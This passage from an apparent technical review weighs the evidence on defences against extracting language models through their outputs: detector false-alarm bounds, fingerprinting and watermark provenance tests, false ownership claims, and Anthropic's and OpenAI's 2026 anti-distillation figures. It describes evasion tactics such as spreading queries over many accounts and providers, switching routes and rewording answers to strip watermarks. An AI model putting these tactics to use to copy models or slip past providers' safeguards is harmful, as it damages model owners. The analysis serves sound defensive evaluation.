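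### How many honest windows are enough

MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms on those four honest batches, which gives a measured FPR of 0%. To see how little this establishes, suppose the true FPR is p and the batches are independent. The chance of seeing no alarms in n batches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

a one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR. For four batches it is 53%. PRADA's measured 25% is no more informative: one alarm in four fits any true rate between about 1% and 75%.

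| Honest cases tested, none flagged | Upper bound on FPR |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For n cases, the bound is close to 3/n when n is more than about 20. So showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest windows without an alarm, or 4.5 million queries at 1,500 per window.

The TPRs in the benchmark are more reliable because each is based on 20 batches. The detector flagged none of the 20 SeqKD batches, so by the same formula its true TPR for SeqKD is at most 14%. It flagged all 20 QEDKS batches, which implies a true TPR of at least 86%. These limits apply only to the one set of queries used from each attack.

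The June test is far larger, with 50 honest windows per pairing in each of three runs. Some pairings shared their honest traffic, so there were about 1,500 separate windows. The published rates correspond to four false alarms among them. If the windows were independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.6%, and precision in the earlier example could be as low as 13% instead of 24%.

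The windows were not independent. Drawing 50 windows of 1,500 queries takes 75,000 queries, and the evaluation pool was only a fifth of each dataset. Most of the datasets are too small for that, so the same queries must have appeared in many windows. All windows in a run also share a threshold, so a bad threshold affects them all. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR for the medical pairing was 33.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points over three runs. A detector that flags every honest window in one run and none in the other two would produce those figures.

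An owner sets up a detector once and then relies on it, so the number of runs matters more than the number of windows. The June test ran MMD three times on each of ten sets of honest traffic, and it never failed in this way in those 30 runs. By the formula, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% of set-ups.

### Real traffic changes from week to week

In the June test, the reference and the honest test windows were random parts of the same dataset, so honest traffic could not change between calibration and use. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found that in 90% of them the data had at least some sampling bias, meaning it did not properly represent the real problem. They also warn against ignoring the order in which data arrived, because attacks and technology change over time.

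Khilar applied an MMD window test to successive weeks of WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The threshold was set from past weeks to give a 1% false positive rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The topics people ask about change over time, and users also shift topics together, for example when a homework deadline sends many students to the same problems. A threshold based on random samples from a fixed collection does not account for either effect.

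Detection was also lower than in June, when MMD caught at least 93.7% of windows with a 10% attack. This time, each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, which each sent about as many queries as a typical user and together made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window. MMD caught 60% of campaigns that sent generated maths problems, 32% of those that sent coding tasks and 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions. When Khilar set the detectors to the same 1% false-alarm rate on the weeks under test, MMD caught 58% of the maths campaigns, and two other detectors caught more.

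The bound on the FPR also changes when the data are grouped by week. One of Khilar's detectors raised no alarm in 960 honest windows, for which the formula would give an FPR below 0.3%. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share topics and events. Khilar therefore counts weeks instead of windows, which gives a bound of 12%.

MMD also flagged 27% of campaigns made up of real users' prompts on closely related topics. The queries in such a campaign are indistinguishable from those of a class working on the same assignment.

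## Telling copied models from independent ones

An attack made up of ordinary-looking queries may go unnoticed until a rival releases a suspiciously similar model. The owner can then try to show that the model was copied. This comes too late to prevent the extraction, and the owner may never get to test a copy that the attacker keeps private. But evidence of copying could support a lawsuit or persuade a hosting company to remove the model. Wrongly identifying an independent model as a copy would harm its developer.

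### How DuFFin compares two models

Fingerprinting methods look for behaviour that a copy would share with the victim model, without changing the victim's answers. *DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the victim and the suspect with two secret sets of probes.

The first set consists of prompts about safety, common sense and maths. A small language model, the extractor, turns each response into an embedding. Its training pulls together the embeddings of a model and its known descendants, and pushes apart those of unrelated models. The first distance is

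d_T = −(1/|X|) Σ cos(e_victim(x), e_suspect(x)), summed over the prompts x in the set X,

where e is the embedding of a model's response. The second set consists of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, such as law and physics, and the second distance, d_K, counts the questions on which the two models choose different options. The final score is a weighted sum, d = α·d_T + β·d_K, and a low score suggests that the suspect derives from the victim.

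Yan and colleagues tested DuFFin on 32 publicly available models. They measured how well DuFFin's score separated each protected model's descendants from all the other models, and the AUC was at least 0.99 for all four protected models. When they had another model paraphrase the responses and rewrite the questions, the AUC fell to 0.90 for two of three protected models and stayed at 1.00 for the third.

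The 32 models come from only five families, and members of a family tend to answer alike. The high AUCs are therefore weaker evidence about a new, unrelated family than they would be if the 32 models were unrelated to each other.

Some of the detailed results also conflict. For one descendant of Mistral, the AUC is 0.79 with the first set of probes, 0.10 with the second and 1.00 with both. If all three figures used the same independent models, 21% of those models were closer to the victim than the descendant was on the first set and 90% were on the second, so at least 11% were closer on both. Any positive weighting of the two sets would still rank those models ahead of the descendant, so the AUC with both could not be 1.00.

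A more important limitation for extraction is that DuFFin was designed for a different kind of copying. The descendants in its tests were made by further training or compressing the protected model's own weights. A surrogate starts from other weights and learns only from the protected model's answers.

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on answers from its own R1 model. DuFFin identified the result as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B with an AUC of 1.0, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the fingerprint survives distillation. But in an extraction case, R1 would be the victim and Qwen2.5-14B only the attacker's starting point. In this test, Yan and colleagues did not check whether DuFFin could trace the distilled model to R1.

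### An AUC of 0.167 from seven models

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues applied only the multiple-choice part of DuFFin to real surrogates. They scored each model by how often it chose the same option as the victim, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 508 questions.

| Model | Role | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 54.7% |
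| QEDKS surrogate | Extracted | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Control | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Control | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Extracted | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Extracted | 25.2% |

Three surrogates and four controls make 12 pairs. The QEDKS surrogate ranks above Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two surrogates rank above none of the controls, so the AUC is 2/12, or 0.167.

Seven models are too few to establish that an AUC this far below 0.5 is worse than guessing. If the scores carried no information, the three surrogates would be equally likely to occupy any three of the seven places in the ranking. Four of the 35 possible arrangements give an AUC of 0.167 or less, so a result this low would occur by chance 11% of the time. A perfect AUC would occur by chance one time in 35. The surrogates are also not three separate examples, because SODA starts from the finished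 SeqKD surrogate.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of controls. If QEDKS were the only surrogate, the AUC would be 1 against Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0 against the other two controls.

Those other two models are awkward controls. The highest-scoring model in the table, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, comes from the same developer and generation as the victim, and the two probably shared much of their training data. Developers also often train their small models on answers from their large ones, so it may not be independent of the victim. A test that ranks it first has arguably detected a real relationship between the models, but not the copying the owner was looking for. Two models that answer most questions correctly must also often agree, even if neither was copied from the other.

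The most informative control for these surrogates is Qwen2.5-7B, the model all three started from. Only the QEDKS surrogate agrees with the victim more often than Qwen2.5-7B does, and its lead of 19 percentage points is far larger than the sampling error on 508 questions. The other two surrogates copied so little from the victim that there was hardly anything to detect.

Even the 19 points might not all come from this victim. Qwen2.5-7B has no instruction training, and learning from any competent model's answers might make it better at multiple-choice questions. A stricter control would train the same starting model in the same way on the same questions, but with answers from an unrelated model. If that control also reached 46%, the agreement would not be evidence of copying from this victim.

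### Marks that a surrogate should inherit

A watermark that a surrogate should inherit from the victim's answers is called a provenance signal.

Many such marks use green lists. Before the victim model generates each token, the service uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Green tokens appear in ordinary text at a known rate, γ, and more often in marked text. Someone without the key sees nothing unusual, because the list changes with the preceding tokens.

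Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on marked text acquires a weak preference for the same green tokens, which they call radioactivity. The preference appears only after token sequences that were in the marked training text, because other sequences have unrelated green lists. The test therefore gives the suspect model fresh marked text from the victim, which contains many of those sequences, and checks whether the suspect's next-token predictions are green more often than chance would predict.

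The test gives a p-value, the probability of at least this many green tokens if the suspect model had never been trained on marked text. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of a model's fine-tuning text was marked and the testers could see the model's token probabilities.

The p-value is reliable only if the test counts each sequence once. Suppose γ is 25% and an unmarked model produces 10,000 tokens, of which 400 are the last word of one stock phrase. If that word happens to be green after that phrase, the test counts one chance result 400 times. The expected number of green tokens rises from 2,500 to 2,800, an excess of nearly seven standard deviations. The p-value would then be a few in a trillion, even though the model is unmarked.

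Antidistillation fingerprinting, or ADFP, tries to make the mark easier to inherit. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted the proxy method of antidistillation sampling so that it strengthens a mark instead of spoiling the training data. Each token's score changes in proportion to

Δ(t) = q(t) · (1[t is green] − L),

where q(t) is the probability that a small proxy model gives the token, 1[…] is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives 0.6 and 0.1 to two green tokens and 0.3 to a red one. Then L is 0.7, and the changes are +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21. A plain green list would raise both green tokens equally. ADFP mostly raises the likelier one, which a surrogate is more likely to learn.

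To test a suspect, the owner calculates g, the average probability that it gives to green tokens after n different sequences. The p-value is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

When γ is 50% and there are 10,000 sequences, a g of 51% gives a p-value of 0.14 and a g of 53% gives a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 surrogates on marked maths solutions and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the suspect returned only text, came from a different family than the proxy, and had training data that the owner had not seen. ADFP recognised 55% of the marked surrogates without flagging any unmarked one, compared with 24% for a plain green list. The false positive rate was 0% because they set the threshold just beyond the most suspicious unmarked surrogate. The mark also reduced the victim's accuracy, which was 67% at this strength and about 80% at a weaker one. Xu and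 colleagues suggest that a service would mark only the answers it sends to suspicious customers.

GINSEW hides a wave instead of a surplus. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, split the vocabulary into two random halves. A secret function turns each input into a number h between 0 and 1, and the service changes the first half's total probability from Q to

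Q̃ = (Q + ε(1 + cos(f·h))) / (1 + 2ε),

where ε sets the strength and f is a secret frequency. With Q at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, the total swings between 0.36 and 0.64 as h changes. To test a suspect, the owner measures the same total over many inputs and looks for a wave of frequency f. The score is the power at that frequency divided by the average power at other frequencies, so a value near 1 means that nothing stands out. Zhao, Wang and Li write that the method does not aim to prevent extraction, because an attacker can behave just like an ordinary user.

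### Why the test needs a clean surrogate

Liu and colleagues ran each provenance test on the matched clean surrogates as well as the marked ones. The radioactivity test gave these p-values.

| Attack | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 2.61 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.54 × 10⁻⁸ |

An owner who tested only the marked QEDKS surrogate would have put the odds of an innocent explanation at about one in 39 million. But the unmarked surrogate gave practically the same result, so at any fixed threshold of 10⁻⁷ or higher, the owner would have wrongly concluded that it had learned from marked text. The unmarked SODA surrogate would also have failed the common 5% test, while its marked counterpart would have passed.

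A p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ from a clean model is far too small to be due to chance, so one of the test's assumptions must have failed. Liu and colleagues do not explain the result. Repetition is a plausible cause, because QEDKS builds its questions from templates, and its surrogate may produce many stock phrases that the test did not fully account for.

The other two marks left no useful trace either. ADFP's p-values were all above 0.88. GINSEW's scores were around 10⁻²⁰ for both clean and marked surrogates, although even a model without the mark should score near 1. Numbers that small look like rounding error, so the apparent 24-fold increase for QEDKS means very little.

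These failures do not contradict the original papers, because the benchmark's surrogates were trained for far fewer updates. Xu and colleagues trained theirs for about 930, compared with about 31 for the benchmark's SeqKD surrogate.

In a real dispute, the owner cannot train a clean counterpart of the suspect, because only the suspect's developer knows how it was trained. As a partial substitute, the owner can use the suspect's public starting model, if they can identify it, or other models trained for similar purposes. The owner can also repeat the test with, say, 999 random keys that the service never used. An innocent model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a stronger result for the real key than for all the unused ones, even if it repeats itself constantly. For the clean QEDKS surrogate, some of the unused keys would probably have given tiny p-values too, exposing the problem.

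### Rewording the answers before training

Liu and colleagues also tested the three marks against their paraphrasing and translating attackers, using SeqKD surrogates. To show that rewording defeats a mark, a test must first show that training on the marked answers raises the surrogate's score above a clean surrogate's, and then that rewording the answers lowers it.

ADFP and GINSEW failed the first step, so the test can't show whether an attacker can evade them. Radioactivity's p-value changed as expected, falling with the mark and rising again with either kind of rewording, more with translation than with paraphrasing. However, the p-value for the marked surrogate was 0.31, too high for an owner to use as evidence, so there was hardly anything for an attacker to evade.

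The weaker signals came with lower fidelity and some loss of accuracy in the surrogates. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by zero to four points, depending on the mark, while translation lowered it by five to eleven.

### False accusations

A false positive here means accusing a developer who copied nothing. Honest owners will make some false accusations, and if few of the models they test are copies, most of their accusations can be wrong even with a strict p-value threshold.

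*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), presented at USENIX Security in 2024, examines how a dishonest owner could win a case against an innocent developer. This is a different team from the one behind the benchmark. They studied image classifiers, where an owner typically registers a set of probe images with unusual labels. A judge then checks how often the suspect model gives those labels, and upholds the claim if the share exceeds a threshold.

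The dishonest accuser registers adversarial examples as probes. These altered images often fool many independently trained models, not just the one the accuser used to make them. The accuser can make this more likely by training several more models and choosing alterations that fool all of them. None of this requires access to the suspect's model, so the accuser can register the probes before that model exists.

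The table shows results for one fingerprinting scheme. The judge can set the threshold at the highest score of any independent model, at the lowest score of any extracted model, or at an average of the two groups' scores. In the first two rows, the accuser's model and the suspect had different architectures and training images. The third suspect was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service.

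| Suspect | Threshold from independent models | Average | Threshold from extracted models | Innocent suspect's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 28% | 57.5% | 87% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet classifier | 14% | 30% | 46% | 72.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 21% | 28.5% | 36% | 68.4% |

The independent models scored above even the strictest threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attacked six schemes in all, and every false claim succeeded at the average threshold. On CIFAR-10, the strictest threshold stopped the false claims under two of the six, but a threshold that high also lets a real thief avoid detection by altering the copy slightly.

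The lowest threshold is set so that no independent model in the judge's calibration exceeds it, so the measured false positive rate there is zero. That figure applies only to probes made by an honest owner. In this setting the accuser is an adaptive attacker too, who raises the false positive rate instead of lowering the true positive rate.

The most practical remedy that Liu, Zhang and colleagues discuss also uses control models. The judge privately trains several independent models and runs the accuser's probes on them. If all of them test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. The judge also has to limit how many claims each accuser can bring, or the accuser could extract the control models and design probes that don't flag them. The judge can instead generate the probes, but this does not work for every scheme. Developers can protect themselves from false accusations by training their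 models to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut the innocent suspect's score from 94.3% to 32.5% but also lowered its accuracy by about three points.

*FIT-Print* (2025) extended the attack to three other fingerprinting methods, which compare the outputs of two models directly. After the attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. The paper proposes targeted fingerprints, which require the suspect's outputs to match a specified pattern rather than just resemble the accuser's.

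Marks in a language model's text are open to a simpler fraud. A dishonest owner could try a million keys on an innocent model and present the best one. By luck alone, that key would have a p-value of about one in a million. A judge can rule this out by accepting only a key that the owner registered before the suspect model's release. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also require probe images to be registered before release, but this does not stop their attack.

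## Anthropic's published figures for Claude in 2026

Most of the results so far come from experiments in which researchers acted as both attacker and model owner. A company that runs a language-model service has real attackers and customers, so its figures could provide information that experiments cannot. Anthropic published such figures on 12 October 2026, when it described defences it had added to Claude in the preceding months.

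The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 许 describes three layers. The first restricts which accounts and models can reuse earlier reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. The third imposes tighter usage limits and charges on accounts that keep trying. Anthropic also bans accounts.

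| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens extracted by distillers, down 10 to 100 times | Text taken in the extraction that Anthropic recognised |
| Classifier FPR below 0.1% | Honest requests that the classifier wrongly flags |
| Tens of thousands of accounts banned, some within two hours | Enforcement, including any mistakes |
| 80.4% and 71.8% on a coding test | Task accuracy of surrogates trained on full traces and on summaries |

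None of these is a measure of fidelity, and none is a true-positive rate.

### Counting the tokens that attackers took

Anthropic estimates, on "early evidence", that distillers now collect around 90 to 99 percent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower", which is the same range. Attackers at one end of this range get ten times as much as at the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that the figures are Anthropic's own estimates and that nobody has measured the reduction independently.

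The company can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose attackers took 1,000 million tokens a month before the defences, and the company recognised 80% of this. Afterwards they take 200 million, but the company recognises only 10%, because the attackers who remain are the ones who hide best. The recognised total falls from 800 million to 20 million, a 40-fold reduction, while the true reduction is fivefold. In general,

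true reduction = measured reduction × (share recognised after / share recognised before).

If Anthropic became better at recognising extraction over the same period, the published figure would instead be too low. Outsiders cannot tell which happened.

The volume can also fall for reasons unrelated to the defences. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. If MiniMax had finished collecting its data, the recognised volume would have dropped by almost 80% without any new defence. The reduction reported in October is larger than that, and the defences probably caused much of it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much.

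许 reports that one of the new restrictions applies only to API accounts opened after 31 August 2026, so the company could compare extraction from newer and older accounts in the same weeks. This would help a little, but it would be an imperfect control because attackers who knew about the restriction would prefer the older accounts.

Estimating the damage to the surrogate from a reduction in volume also requires knowing how the surrogate was trained. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, cutting the attacker's queries from 4,000 to 250 lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 33 points with plain training but by only five with a better method.

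For Claude, the absolute number of remaining traces matters as much as the percentage. A hypothetical campaign that collected 10 billion reasoning tokens, at 5,000 tokens per trace, would have two million traces. A reduction of 90% to 99% would leave between 20,000 and 200,000. By comparison, the attacker in *DistillGuard* trained on 10,000 answers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real starting volume, so outsiders can't say whether the remaining data is enough to train a good surrogate.

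### What a full trace is worth

Anthropic also tested how much the traces help an attacker. It trained one surrogate on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of the reasoning. According to 许, the first fixed 80.4% (402) of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the second fixed 71.8% (359). The gap is about three standard errors, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain it, although differences between training runs could account for part of it.

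The 8.6 points are a difference in capability, not fidelity. The test compares an attacker who has all the traces with one who has none, so it does not measure the new defences. A real attacker who still gets between 1% and 10% of the previous volume would presumably score between the two.

An attacker who cannot get the full traces can still train on the summaries, much as an attacker of an image classifier can still train on labels when the owner hides the probabilities. On these figures, even perfect protection of the traces would leave the attacker with a surrogate that solves 71.8% of the problems.

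The published scores also omit the surrogate's score before any training on Claude's output, so the share of the extraction gain that summaries remove is unknown. With hypothetical starting scores of 40% and 65%, the share would be 21% and 56% respectively.

OpenAI found a difference in the same direction in cybersecurity. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained one base model either on exact traces or on summaries and final answers. The version trained on exact traces generally did better on the tests. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, adds that the training included a light round of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. This makes the result more convincing, because that step could have erased the advantage.

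Both companies want to show that their traces are worth protecting, but the two results agree, and a surrogate probably does learn more from a worked solution than from a summary of it.

### An FPR without a TPR

许 and Radar Digital both report that the classifier's FPR is below 0.1%, but neither reports a TPR. The FPR alone doesn't show how many attacks the classifier stops, because a classifier that never blocked anything would also have an FPR below 0.1%.

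Anthropic compares the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, according to 许. The comparison may be fair, but it does not give a detection rate. Readers also cannot work out the precision. If one request in a thousand were an extraction attempt, an FPR of 0.1% would mean that about half of all blocks were mistakes, even if the classifier caught every attempt. At a TPR of 50%, about two-thirds of blocks would be mistakes.

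Attackers changed their methods in response to earlier defences, and 许 writes that the classifier has stopped several new kinds of attempt. But this does not show which attempts the classifier missed. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic admits that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent effort to get round all the new protections together, and that it does not know how long the results will last. The reduction of 90% to 99% therefore applies to attackers who had had little time to adapt or had not tried very hard.

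### From one request to one customer

The classifier blocks requests, so the FPR is presumably a share of honest requests. Customers care how often their work is interrupted, and false blocks add up over many requests, as false alarms do over many windows. The table gives the chance of at least one false block, assuming errors are independent.

| Honest requests sent | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% |
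|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the false-block rate is 0.1%, the limit Anthropic states, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false block. A program that uses Claude to write code can easily send that many, since a single task can involve dozens. The actual rate could be far below 0.1%, and the right-hand column shows how much difference that would make.

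The false blocks will probably fall mostly on certain customers. Suppose one honest request in 200 asks Claude to explain how it reached an answer, and all the false blocks fall on those requests. An overall FPR of 0.1% would then be an FPR of 20% on those requests. Most customers would never see a false block, while a teacher or an auditor who needs explanations might see several a day.

Anthropic has reported both units, traffic and organisations, for a different safeguard. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company estimated that its measures against using Claude to develop competing models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the measures would affect about 30% of their requests. The estimate includes both intended and mistaken interventions, so it is not an FPR, but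 publishing the same two figures for the distillation classifier's false blocks would answer most of the questions above.

### What the defences cost

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block before Claude answers. Radar Digital reports that the charge applies to categories, including distillation, in which the safeguards' false positive rate is below 0.1%. A customer can therefore pay for a legitimate request that the safeguards block by mistake.

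If blocked requests cost about as much as others, charging for false blocks would add no more than 0.1% to customers' bills on average, though the customers with the most false blocks would pay most of it. For an attacker, the charge can be large. If the classifier blocks 99 of every 100 attempts and each attempt costs the same, one successful extraction costs as much as 100 requests. Without the charge, the attacker would pay only for the attempt that succeeded.

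Some developers also had to change their software to work with the restrictions on earlier reasoning. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Academic measures of utility cost leave out this loss because the owner in an experiment has no income to lose. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that this gives a company a financial reason to leave them alone.

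O'Shei points out another drawback of OpenAI's restrictions, which applies equally to Anthropic's. Developers use the reasoning trace to notice when an automated process starts to go wrong, and a summary may omit the first sign of trouble. Neither an FPR nor the accuracy of the final answers would measure this loss.

### Attacks spread over accounts and providers

The February disclosure shows why figures for single accounts can mislead. Sixteen million exchanges over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts averages roughly 670 per account. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over 30 days that would be about 22 exchanges a day, which is ordinary use for a programmer.

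The average number of exchanges per account also differed greatly between the campaigns. Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 each. Accounts in the other campaigns averaged fewer than 600. A rule that flagged any account after 1,000 exchanges might have caught Moonshot's accounts and missed most of the others.

The "tens of thousands" of bans could amount to only one or two proxy networks, since one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Anthropic wrote in February that a new account replaces each banned one. Even a ban within two hours may come too late, because an account that sends a request every ten seconds sends 720 in that time, more than the February average per account.

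An account may not correspond to one customer. The proxy network mixed extraction with requests from unrelated people, so it is unclear what a correct flag would be. If a tenth of an account's traffic is extraction, a ban stops the attacker but also cuts off people who may have copied nothing. Calculating a true or false positive rate per account requires a rule for labelling such cases, and different rules would give different rates.

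Linking accounts avoids some of these problems because it allows detection to target whole campaigns, which are much harder to hide than single accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. If a detector has only a 5% chance of flagging any one account, and the results are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one account in a campaign of 100. The links may then lead to the rest.

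Linking accounts also makes mistakes larger, because one wrong link could lead to the closure of every account on a shared office network. Anthropic says it attributed each of the three campaigns with "high confidence" and lists the kinds of evidence it used, but it gives no error rate for linking accounts.

A single company cannot see the whole campaign. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models. It says that six Chinese companies spread their operations over several providers, platforms and routes to avoid detection at any single point. Some requests go through resellers that hide who sent them, and when a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another.

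A hypothetical campaign sends one provider 24,000 queries from 40 accounts, or 600 per account. If the attacker instead splits the queries evenly across four providers, with 40 accounts at each, every account sends 150 queries and every provider sees 6,000. Even a provider that pools all its traffic has only a quarter of the evidence, which weakens detection in the same way as a shorter window.

Anthropic's main figure is also limited because attackers can switch models. Extraction from Claude could fall by 99% while attackers collected as much as before by using other companies' models. According to 许, Anthropic warns that attackers can move to less protected models.

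The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records to find such campaigns. They also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. However, the advisory describes attackers who check the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. Companies that follow this advice should therefore test their anti-distillation methods against an attacker who inspects the data before training, which the October benchmark did not do.

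Better sharing would also need common units. The agencies refer to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, Anthropic's February disclosure gives numbers of exchanges and accounts, and its October figures are for reasoning tokens. Because an exchange may contain a few dozen tokens or many thousands, these figures cannot be combined into one estimate of how much extraction takes place.

### What OpenAI published

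OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. The disclosure describes what the company observed, whom it held responsible and how it responded, but has no section on measuring the defences. OpenAI first observed activity in the first week of July, though the campaign may have begun earlier.

OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot AI in February, and the joint advisory did so in September. These accusations support each other only to the extent that they rest on separate evidence, and companies and agencies that share information may be relying on some of the same evidence.

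In November, OpenAI added measurements in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which has separate sections on resistance to extraction and on enforcement against campaigns. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a figure with the same weaknesses as Anthropic's.

The measure of resistance is more informative. O'Shei reports that in internal tests, attackers trying to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers knew about every attempt, so they also counted extractions that the defences missed. Anthropic's token estimate may leave out such extractions, although it has the advantage of coming from real attackers.

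The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% means an attacker would need about 500 attempts per successful extraction instead of two. If each attempt costs the same, a success becomes 270 times as expensive. These figures may overstate the protection against the best attack. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes the rates as averages, and the company used six attacking models. If five of them never succeeded and all six made the same number of attempts, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2% of the time. A real attacker would choose that model and need about 83 attempts per success.
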